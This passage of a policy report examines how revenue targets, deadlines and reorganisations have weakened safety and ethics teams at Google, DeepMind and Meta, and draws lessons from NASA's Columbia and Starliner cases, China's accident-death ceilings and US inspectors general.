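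Dean apologised for how Google had handled Gebru's departure, and the company changed some of its policies. Fortune (2021) reported that Marian Croak, an executive who had been working on the reliability of Google's services, would take over the Ethical AI team and other fairness researchers, and would report to Dean. Croak said the field was full of conflict and that she wanted a more diplomatic conversation. She may have been sincere, but her appointment left the researchers under Dean, who was a party to the dispute.

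### Bard and the Responsible Innovation team

Google also had a Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's published AI principles. The team came under pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Bard, Google's competing chatbot, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. The head of Responsible Innovation, Jen Gennai, changed their document before it went to senior managers. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead.

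If the reviewers' account is right, the head of the team softened its finding, so the executives above her did not need to overrule anyone. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report from the same month, in which workers said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in order to catch up with ChatGPT.

Gennai left her post around the start of 2024. By then her team had reviewed more than 500 projects in a year, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google moved 90% of the team to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of the company's services. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, as OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* noted.

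### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to protect itself from commercial pressure by changing its legal status. Its founders negotiated with Google for years, and their proposals included turning DeepMind into something like a nonprofit. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the founders did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, according to The Verge Today. Google had also agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company, but never named its members.

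Autonomy might not have made much difference at DeepMind, since OpenAI's nonprofit board had it and still failed to remove Sam Altman permanently. But DeepMind's founders wanted protection from Google, which would have had to give up control to grant it. Anthropic's founders could set up a trust because they still controlled the company.

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and run it since 2010, became chief executive of the merged unit, Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind was now responsible for Gemini, the model family Google needed to compete with OpenAI, so DeepMind's safety staff now worked in a product organisation.

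### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short model card about three weeks later and added more detail in the following months. Outside experts criticised the first version for its lack of detail. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it in a letter of breaking that promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

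Google explained the delay mainly by saying that the March release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Gennai had made a similar argument about Bard two years earlier. A company can have good reasons to try out a product before finishing its paperwork, but calling these releases experimental did not reduce the risks to the members of the public who were already using them.

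Google said it had done the tests, and the delay does not show otherwise. But outsiders cannot use a report published after the release to object beforehand. xAI took about twice as long as Google to publish its report on Grok 4.

### Who can stop a Gemini release?

Google DeepMind has several bodies that review safety. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page that predates the changes of August 2026, describes the first two below, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the others:

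- The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility.
- The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from future systems. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, led it.
- The Launch Review forum approves the release of models.
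- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations to the board and management.

The councils' named leaders are all executives, so the councils belong to the second line in the IIA's terms. Only the AGI Futures Council includes directors, and its role is advisory, whereas OpenAI's board committee can halt a release.

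Google's safety framework has become less clear about the councils' role. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that bodies such as the two safety councils would review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. The AGI Safety Council would periodically check that staff were following the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April 2026 version, names no council. Under it, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a risk is acceptable, and its governance section is three sentences long.

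*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, criticized the new version for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary also praised Google for starting to manage some risks earlier and for stronger security against insiders. The councils may well do what they did before, but staff who want to challenge a release can no longer point to a public document that specifies whose approval it needs.

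The framework also lets Google consider what rival models already offer when it decides whether a model that could help people do serious harm is safe to release. Google reasons that if similar models with few safeguards are available, one more adds little risk. This is logical for each company, but if every developer applied the same test, the most careless one would set the standard for the rest.

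### The reorganisation of 2026

Google was behind its main rivals by the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several senior researchers had left, including a Gemini project leader who went to OpenAI. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) added that several employees had publicly said they resigned over an April agreement to let the US military use Google's technology.

On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was to report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and would not have the title of chief executive himself (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In their memos to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for long-term questions about AGI.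 Pichai also told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

Weeks later, news broke that about 90 people would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. Some of the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, while others studied how chatbots affect their users. They feared they would lose access to Gemini's developers and so be unable to ask the right questions. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

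The move to global affairs gives the team a kind of separation that auditors want. The division is not responsible for shipping Gemini, so the team no longer works for the executive whose deadlines its findings might upset. But the division's job includes persuading governments that Google can be trusted, which gives its leaders a different reason to dislike bad news. Auditors also insist on unrestricted access to information, and the team doubted that it would keep the access it had.

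The explanation Google gave for this move is hard to square with one it gave in 2024.

| Date | Change at Google | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Croak takes over the Ethical AI and other fairness teams | More diplomatic debate |
| Around the start of 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation moves to Trust and Safety | The work will continue in a stronger form |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI staff in Google Research move to DeepMind | They will be closer to where Google builds its models |
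| September 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff leave DeepMind for global affairs | Responsibility teams will be closer together |

In April 2024, Google argued in *Building for our AI future* that responsibility staff should sit near the people building models. In 2026 it moved such staff away from those people. Both arrangements have advantages, but Google did not report learning anything in between that made closeness to the models less important. Each move also disrupted the working relationships that, according to Ali and colleagues, ethics staff depend on.

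### Meta's integrity and Responsible AI teams

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had a civic integrity team that worked on election interference, political misinformation and incitement to violence. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company broke up the team and spread its staff across a larger integrity organisation. Facebook said the change would let it apply the team's methods more widely. Frances Haugen, a member of the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, said the break-up convinced her that the company would not invest enough to keep its products from being dangerous.

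Five weeks after the break-up, supporters of Donald Trump who had organised partly on Facebook attacked the US Capitol. Nobody can say whether an intact team would have made a difference. The timing of the break-up suggests that the company saw the work as an election project, which fits Rakova and colleagues' finding that companies mostly react to outside pressure.

Meta's Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023. Its first leader was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later ran OpenAI's Preparedness team. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that the team concentrated on bias in algorithms while other staff struggled to deal with misinformation and polarisation. She found that managers dropped changes to Facebook's algorithms if they reduced user engagement too much, and that employees whose pay and reviews depended on completing projects learned to avoid such changes.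 Facebook disputed her account.

In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most of its members into the group building generative AI products and the rest into AI infrastructure. The company said they would continue to support responsible development. *Business Insider* had already reported that earlier cuts had left the team a shell, and that it had never had much autonomy.

### Bonuses for social progress and automated reviews

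In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, told staff that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on the major social issues facing the company, such as misinformation and harmful content. Earlier bonus goals had emphasised growth and engagement.

The change seems close to what ethics staff at other companies wanted, but the company gave the social goal no fixed weight, and directors judged performance as a whole. An engineer who delayed a feature for safety reasons could not tell how much, if anything, this would add to their bonus, and might still miss a growth target in the next performance review. Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar and no bonus. His wealth depends on the share price, and the new scheme did not change that. The company broke up the civic integrity team less than two years later.

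NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features for privacy and safety risks. Under the plan, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any conditions they had to meet before launching. People would still review some projects, but often only if the product team asked them to. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex problems.

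Automation could help an overworked team, because software applies the same rule to every project and managers can't sway the result by threatening a reviewer's career. But the software relies on product teams to describe their own projects, and an engineer who is in a hurry or hasn't thought of a danger could leave out something a human reviewer would have asked about. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, citing progress with automation.

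### The limit on fighting scam advertisements

The clearest evidence that a financial target restrained an integrity team comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025. The documents show that Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists the articles among the reporters' prize-winning work.

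In the first half of 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a February 2025 document described in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Fortune (2025) put the limit at about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, so the limit was less than 4% of that income. The team could probably have removed more than 4% of those advertisements, because another advertiser would often have bought the space, but most would have stayed.

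Other rules also limited enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It often let advertisers below that threshold keep running ads, sometimes at higher prices, which it described as a deterrent. When staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, managers wanted assurance that the growth teams would not object. Leaders usually weaken a safety function in other ways. Here the team kept its jobs and its access to information, and could presumably report what it liked, but a cap on lost revenue limited what anyone could do about its findings.

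Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed much of this. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. TribLive reports that, according to the documents, leaders had also decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to, and that Stone denied this was company policy. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* gives the same figures.

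Meta had also given its staff targets for reducing scams. In a later Reuters report, carried by Carrier Management (2025), Stone said that the company set "aggressive targets" for the countries with the most scams. So targets can also help an integrity team. But user reports are an imperfect measure of scams, because they also fall when people stop bothering to report them. Reuters also found that when Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Stone replied that removing an advertisement from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms. That is true, but the deletions made the problem look smaller than it was to anyone relying on those searches.

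The documents are leaked and incomplete, and Reuters chose which parts to publish. In his reply, however, Stone accepted that the figure existed and disputed how strictly it applied. If it was only a projection, there should be cases in which the team exceeded it with managers' approval, but Meta has not published any.

### What long tenure did and did not do

Pichai has run Google since 2015, and Zuckerberg has run Facebook since he founded it in 2004. Neither company changed its chief executive during any of these events but, as at OpenAI, stable leadership did not keep the teams below it stable.

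The timing of the reorganisations fits changes in outside pressure better than it fits long tenure. A chief executive's tenure cannot explain why a team grew in one year and shrank in another if the same person was in charge throughout. Facebook expanded its election work after the scandals that followed the 2016 US election and broke up the civic integrity team once the 2020 election was over. Google's responsible AI teams lost influence after ChatGPT threatened its business.

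Long tenure may still have made it easier for leaders to ignore objections. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he has less reason than most chief executives to fear directors or shareholders if an integrity failure becomes public. Pichai does not control Alphabet, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes and have kept him as chief executive.

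The advertising documents also allow a rough test of the idea that leaders who expect to stay are more careful. Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines over scam advertisements, while the riskiest ones brought in about $7 billion a year. The company would come out ahead by letting most of the advertisements run, so Zuckerberg's long tenure gave him no financial reason to stop them, even if he was certain to still be chief executive when the fines arrived.

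The tenure of the leader directly above a team may matter more. Hassabis ran DeepMind for 16 years, and the responsibility team was moved out within weeks of his stepping back. He may have been protecting it, but the move was part of a wider plan to integrate DeepMind into Google. Any protection also had limits, since the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late while he was in charge.

### Targets or reorganisations?

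Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, obtained figures on the results of a Meta team that policed Chinese advertisers. While the team was at work, revenue from advertisements for scams and other banned products fell from about 19% of Meta's revenue in China to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%.

On these figures, the reorganisation undid most of the team's work. But the team was reducing Meta's revenue, and an internal document linked the decision to pause its work to a change in strategy and an intervention by Zuckerberg. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. If the document is right, Meta used the reorganisation to enforce a financial priority, and its revenue goals did more to limit the team than the reorganisation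 itself.

Google is harder to judge. Its repeated reorganisations are well documented, and there is no public sign of a limit on how much revenue a safety objection may cost. The reported changes to the Bard review happened before the company split up Responsible Innovation, which suggests that competition with OpenAI was already affecting the team's findings. To assess the later moves, outsiders would need to know how often each team asked for a model to be delayed or changed, and how often those requests succeeded, before and after the team moved.

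## Targets in public bodies: NASA's shuttle programme and China's limits on accidental deaths

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that would show how a target affected a safety team at Google or Meta, but two older cases from government are better documented. After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts on 1 February 2003, investigators spent seven months going through the agency's emails, budgets and recordings of meetings. China's central government set yearly limits on accidental deaths, and two economists compared the limits with the deaths that provinces reported. NASA's managers were trying to meet a launch date, while the Chinese officials were trying to meet a safety target.

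### Who paid for shuttle safety

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam fell off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. Sixteen days later, during the return to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) puts as much blame on NASA's organisation and culture as on the foam.

Each of NASA's main centres for human space flight had its own safety staff. The shuttle programme bought their services out of its own budget, so its managers decided how much safety work they could afford. The investigators objected that the programme was paying the experts who were supposed to oversee it. The programme also had authority over the launch schedule, costs, technical requirements and waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose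 failure could destroy the craft and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he organised a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent, but it covered his own work. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate for each flight but had no direct command over the safety staff at the centres.

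NASA had received many warnings about this arrangement.

| Year | Reviewer | Finding or proposal | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Rogers Commission, on the loss of the shuttle Challenger | Create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency | Created the office without the direct authority |
| 1990 | General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor | The centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw | Did not centralise the funding |
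| 1999 | Shuttle Independent Assessment Team | The safety organisation was not independent enough, and cost-cutting was eroding the management of risk | Drew up a plan to improve communication |
| 2002 | A task force supported by the RAND Corporation | Give an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch | Had not done so when Columbia flew |

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, was less critical. In 1996 it judged that NASA's safety staff were still independent of the people running operations, but noted that the main contractor's safety staff were not. The panel and Congress's auditor may have disagreed about NASA because the panel looked mainly at reporting lines and the auditor at money.

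### Budget cuts and the contractor's fees

Daniel Goldin ran NASA from April 1992 to November 2001, longer than any other administrator. He wanted to do more with less, and the shuttle was the obvious place to save money. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that covers NASA's history and management, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The programme's total workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002, and the number of NASA's own employees in it fell by more than half.

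In 1994 Goldin told an audience that the repeated warnings that his cuts would affect shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, resigned in 1996 after failing to persuade Goldin not to move its management to Johnson Space Center. O'Connor considered the move unsafe because NASA had managed the programme that way before it lost Challenger. In 1999 Goldin told the White House that the shuttle budget was too small to pay for important safety improvements. He was still in charge when the results of his cuts became clear, as the case for keeping leaders longer predicts. But by then he had been in the job for seven years, and many of the experienced engineers had left.

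The private company that prepared the shuttles had its own reasons to cut costs. In 1996 NASA gave much of the work, including many safety inspections, to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace firms. The company had to pass a set of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fees, which rewarded results such as launching on time and landing successfully. It also kept 35% of any costs it saved, so dropping an inspection that cost $1 million a year could gain it $350,000 a year.

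The gates were a sensible idea, because a company cannot make up for failing a fixed condition by doing well on something else. But a company could still pass them while gradually becoming less careful. A safe landing reveals little about whether the people who prepared the shuttle were careful or lucky, whereas anyone can see a late launch or a lower bill. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem. The accident investigators found no evidence that bringing the work under one firm had by itself made the shuttle more dangerous, but they thought the accompanying transfer of responsibilities had made communication harder.

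### The deadline of 19 February 2004

In 2001 the International Space Station, which NASA was building with other countries, was $4 billion over budget. Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that NASA would have to prove it could control costs and meet its commitments. Otherwise, construction would stop at a reduced version of the station. A week later President George W. Bush nominated O'Keefe to run NASA, which made him responsible for meeting requirements he had helped to set.

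NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module and the last American part of the reduced station, on 19 February 2004. The date seemed realistic at the time. Technical problems and other delays used up the spare days in the schedule, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, meeting it required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date, and more than half the slides in O'Keefe's monthly briefings typically concerned the number of spare days left. Managers planned for staff to work through holidays, added a third shift and cut back some tests. In December they estimated that Node 2 would still be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

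The deadline coincided with a change in how managers treated falling foam. In October 2002 a piece of foam struck one of the booster rockets. It had come off the same part of the tank as the piece that later damaged Columbia. Managers had classified every earlier known loss from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", a formal category for serious problems. This time they only assigned someone to find the cause and propose a correction. The work was due after the next launch, and they later postponed it until after Columbia's. NASA therefore launched both missions before receiving an analysis that might have given it reason not to.

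During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, which foam had hit during launch. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it. The intern Ali and colleagues interviewed had faced a similar demand. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, was also helping to lead preparations for the next launch. If she had concluded that the foam strike was dangerous, she would probably have had to delay that launch.

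The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the safety staff in these discussions as "largely silent". There is no sign that anyone threatened them. They had few resources to analyse the problem themselves, so they could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who knew more than they did. A leader may be able to keep a safety function quiet just by giving it too few analysts.

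The deadline's contribution to the accident is harder to establish. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. The investigators believed the workers. But foam had been hitting shuttles for more than 20 years, and NASA had grown used to it long before anyone chose a date for Node 2, so the deadline explains the decisions of late 2002 better than it explains NASA's tolerance of foam strikes. The investigators inferred that the date was on managers' minds when they made those decisions, but found no one who admitted to being swayed by it.

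### An authority with its own money

To find a better arrangement, the investigators looked at organisations with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, far longer than the heads of OpenAI's safety teams have stayed. The Navy also doesn't let the managers responsible for cost and schedule control technical requirements. The investigators also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

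The investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its powers would include:

- setting technical standards, and being the only body that could waive them;
- deciding which events counted as anomalies;
- analysing hazards across the whole shuttle and not just in separate parts;
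- verifying independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

"The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, according to Warwick's report for Flightglobal. Under the proposal, the authority, unlike internal auditors, would have made such decisions itself, so managers could not have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002 on their own. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and take command of the shuttle's safety staff.

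NASA set up the authority around the start of 2005 under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers the final say over particular technical areas. Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer, succeeded O'Keefe that April and soon changed the design. By 2007 the authority ran mainly through senior engineers at the centres, with separate lines for safety and for astronauts' health. They were paid from outside the programmes' budgets, and disputes with a programme manager could go up to the administrator. Griffin's design moved decisions closer to engineers who knew the hardware, but it also placed those decisions inside centres that relied on large programmes for much of their work, a dependence that was part of the original problem.

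Some reviewers doubted that the agency had changed enough. Before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a task group checked whether NASA had met the 15 recommendations that the investigators considered necessary for a return to flight. Seven of its members wrote separately that NASA's leaders had concentrated on those 15 items and missed chances to deal with the behaviour behind them (SpaceRef published their comments). The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote much of the accident report's chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, warned in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that the agency still faced tight budgets and schedule pressure.

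A decision in June 2006 better shows what had improved. O'Connor, who had resigned over shuttle management in 1996, had returned in 2002 as NASA's head of safety. He and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both advised against the next launch because foam might come off another part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later because NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. Both accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged on the way up.

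Although the flight went well, one safe flight does not show that Griffin's judgement was right. The safety staff had said little in 2003, but in 2006 their chief, O'Connor, put an objection on record, and Griffin had to take responsibility for rejecting it. O'Connor was independent enough to object, though he could not stop a launch. He kept his job until 2011, serving under three permanent administrators.

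### The Starliner flight

NASA faced similar criticism two decades after Columbia. In June 2024 it sent two astronauts to the space station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. The flight was planned to last eight to 14 days, according to Space and Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. Several thrusters failed on the way to the station, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. The astronauts returned in March 2025 on a craft made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

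NASA released an investigation report in February 2026 and retroactively classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The flight had gone without that label for about 20 months, although everyone knew that the thrusters had failed. As with the foam in 2002, the people choosing the category had an interest in protecting a programme.

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware, according to Scientific American. The investigation also found weaknesses in how NASA oversaw Boeing (Wattles, in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*). Isaacman said that wanting two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced NASA's engineering and operational decisions, according to Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test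 Findings, Declares Type A Mishap*. That goal is harder to resist than pressure to meet a launch date, because a second spacecraft also improves safety by giving NASA another way to reach the station if SpaceX's capsule has a serious fault.

These findings suggest that a formal technical authority did not keep the agency's wider goals out of engineering judgements. This conclusion is tentative. The public version of the report is redacted, and work on the technical causes was continuing, according to Smithsonian Magazine. NASA also made the most important decision of the flight cautiously. Boeing believed its capsule could bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA refused to take the risk, and its administrator at the time cited Challenger and Columbia in explaining why.

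The change of leadership probably made it easier to publish such a critical report. Isaacman took over in December 2025 and had no part in the decisions the report criticised. But he was not entirely detached, because he had twice paid to fly in space with SpaceX.

### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

NASA's managers had a target that competed with safety, whereas China made safety itself a target in 2004. Each year the central government set every province a maximum number of deaths for each of several categories of accident. If a province exceeded a limit, its officials were less likely to be promoted. For an ambitious official, this was a much stronger incentive than Microsoft's small bonus for security.

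Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tested whether the ceilings had reduced actual deaths or only the number reported. They compared the deaths each province reported in each category with its ceiling. In every category, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than just below it.

A hypothetical example shows why this pattern is suspicious. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths, and 400 is also the expected number given the state of its roads and mines. The true figure will vary by chance and, if the deaths are independent, its standard deviation will be the square root of 400, or 20. The province has roughly a one in three chance of finishing the year up to 20 deaths below the ceiling, and about the same chance of finishing up to 20 above. Across many provinces and years, accurately reported totals should fall just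 over the limit about as often as just under it. Safer roads and mines would lower the whole range of results, but would not cause a sudden drop in the frequency of totals just above 400.

Fisman and Wang took the sharp break as a sign of manipulation. An official who sees in November that the total has reached 390 might save lives, at least for a while, by closing the most dangerous mines until January. But accidents are too unpredictable for such efforts to keep so many provinces just under their limits. Officials could have left deaths out of the count, moved them into the next year or recorded them under a category that was further below its limit. The totals do not show which methods they used.

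The ceilings may also have saved lives. Some provinces also made city officials' careers depend on safety, and accidental deaths fell further there. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforced each other. This makes sense, because city officials are closer to the mines and roads, and a provincial leader can do little without them. Still, provinces that adopted such rules may have already cared more about safety. The rules also gave more people a reason to hide deaths. Because the decline appears in the same kind of figures that officials had reason to alter, it is hard to say how much of it was real.

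Hidden deaths could also affect later targets. Fisman and Wang found that a province's reported deaths in one year helped to predict its next ceiling. Suppose a province had 420 deaths, reported 399 and received a ceiling of 390 for the following year. If its roads and mines were no safer, it would have to hide 30 deaths instead of 21 to meet the ceiling. Fisman and Wang found no evidence that officials reported extra deaths in good years to get an easier target, though the same link could tempt them to do so.

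Fisman told the American Economic Association that people who design strong incentives should put themselves in a safety inspector's position and consider how the inspector could improve safety and how they could manipulate the measure. He did not conclude that such incentives are bad.

### Why the two problems need different remedies

NASA's deadline put outside pressure on the people judging safety, but the evidence about foam remained in the agency's photographs, databases and emails, and investigators could later use it to show what had gone wrong. China's ceilings applied to the reported deaths, which were the evidence about safety. An investigator who relied on the official figures would have started with wrong numbers and might have praised the provinces that hid the most deaths.

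A safety function that faces a schedule target needs money and authority that do not depend on the schedule. Those protections would not have solved China's problem, because an inspector with a secure budget still has a reason to undercount deaths if promotion depends on the count. The remedy there is to have someone else count the deaths, or to check the count against records that officials do not control, such as those of hospitals and insurers.

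The distinction isn't perfect, because a schedule can also affect what goes into the record. By putting the foam loss of October 2002 in a milder category, shuttle managers made the problem look smaller to anyone who read the files later. The investigators seem to have understood this, since they wanted the independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly.

### What applies to AI developers

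The funding problem applies most directly to AI developers, because their safety teams also depend on the organisation they judge. The Columbia accident suggests that such a team can fail even when managers are not hostile to it, because the research side has more information and more analysts. A developer could copy part of the proposed remedy by giving its safety team a computing budget that research managers cannot cut.

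Similarly, people who want to release an AI model can avoid a safeguard without breaking a rule if they also decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or whether to call it experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The lesson from China applies to any developer that rewards leaders for a low number of safety incidents, or for models that score below a danger threshold. Staff would have reasons to test less thoroughly, or to record a serious incident as a minor one. Outsiders would also find this behaviour much harder to detect than in China. Fisman and Wang could see the clustering because China has about 30 provinces, several categories of accident and new totals each year. A developer that releases a few major models a year does not produce enough results for that kind of test.

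Hospitals, families and journalists may also know about a death that an official leaves out of the count, but if an AI model behaves dangerously during an internal test, perhaps only the company will ever know. The death ceilings relied on superiors' control over promotions, so they would have little effect on a founder who already runs the company and controls most of its votes.

The technical authority would be harder to copy than the separate budget. NASA had written requirements for the shuttle, including one that the tank should not shed debris, so an independent engineer could point to a clear violation. AI developers have few requirements that definite, so an authority over AI models would first have to develop many of the standards it was supposed to enforce.

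NASA also had no rival that would overtake it if it waited. The White House and NASA's own planners set the deadline and could have moved it, though this would have caused some embarrassment and perhaps meant giving up part of the space station. An AI developer can move its own release dates but not its competitors', so a safety authority inside one company would face pressure that the company's chief executive could not remove.

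Outsiders learned what happened at NASA because a public disaster forced the agency to open its files. Investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in reportedly saw only one week of data. If the Columbia investigators had received only data from the week of the launch, they would have missed the October 2002 foam decision.

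## US inspectors general and protection from dismissal

The Columbia investigators wanted to protect NASA's safety experts by giving them their own funding. Congress has also tried to protect critics inside US government agencies, by regulating how leaders may dismiss them. Most large agencies have an inspector general, an official who looks for waste, fraud and mismanagement and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The rules did not prevent President Donald Trump from dismissing 17 inspectors general in one day in January 2025.

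### What inspectors general do

In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose audit units were too weak to deal with it. They proposed putting those units under one official who would answer directly to the department's head and run none of its programmes. Congress created the post in 1976 and added similar posts at 12 agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. A Senate committee argued that this arrangement removed the conflict of interest of having auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. By July 2026 there were 70 inspectors general in posts created by law, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide.

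Inspectors general have staff who audit whole programmes, inspect particular offices and investigate individuals. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, they audited patient waiting times across a regional network of hospitals and investigated employees accused of manipulating waiting times to meet appointment targets. China's death ceilings lacked this kind of check by someone whose career did not depend on the figures.

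An agency's head generally cannot stop an inspector general's audit, except in some cases for national security reasons. Inspectors general can read the agency's records, demand documents from outsiders, hire their own staff and take complaints from employees, whose identities the law protects. They recommend changes but do not run programmes, so managers decide whether to act on the recommendations.

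Reporting rules make findings hard to suppress. Twice a year, each inspector general sends a report to the agency's head, who must pass it to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. For especially serious problems, the limit is seven days. Most inspectors general must also post each audit online within three days of finishing it.

### Appointment, money and dismissal

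The President appoints 35 of the 70 inspectors general with the Senate's approval, including those at all the cabinet departments. The heads of smaller bodies appoint the other 35, and so choose the people who oversee them. The law requires that inspectors general be chosen for their integrity and professional ability, without regard to party. All but two serve for an indefinite period.

An inspector general cannot set the office's budget, but the President's annual budget must show Congress the amount the inspector general originally requested alongside the amount the President proposes. It must also include the inspector general's comments if the proposed amount would seriously hinder the office's work. For larger agencies, Congress then puts the inspector general's money in a separate account, which makes it harder for the agency to spend it on something else. CRS notes that one congressional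 inquiry questioned whether the President was consistently following these budget rules.

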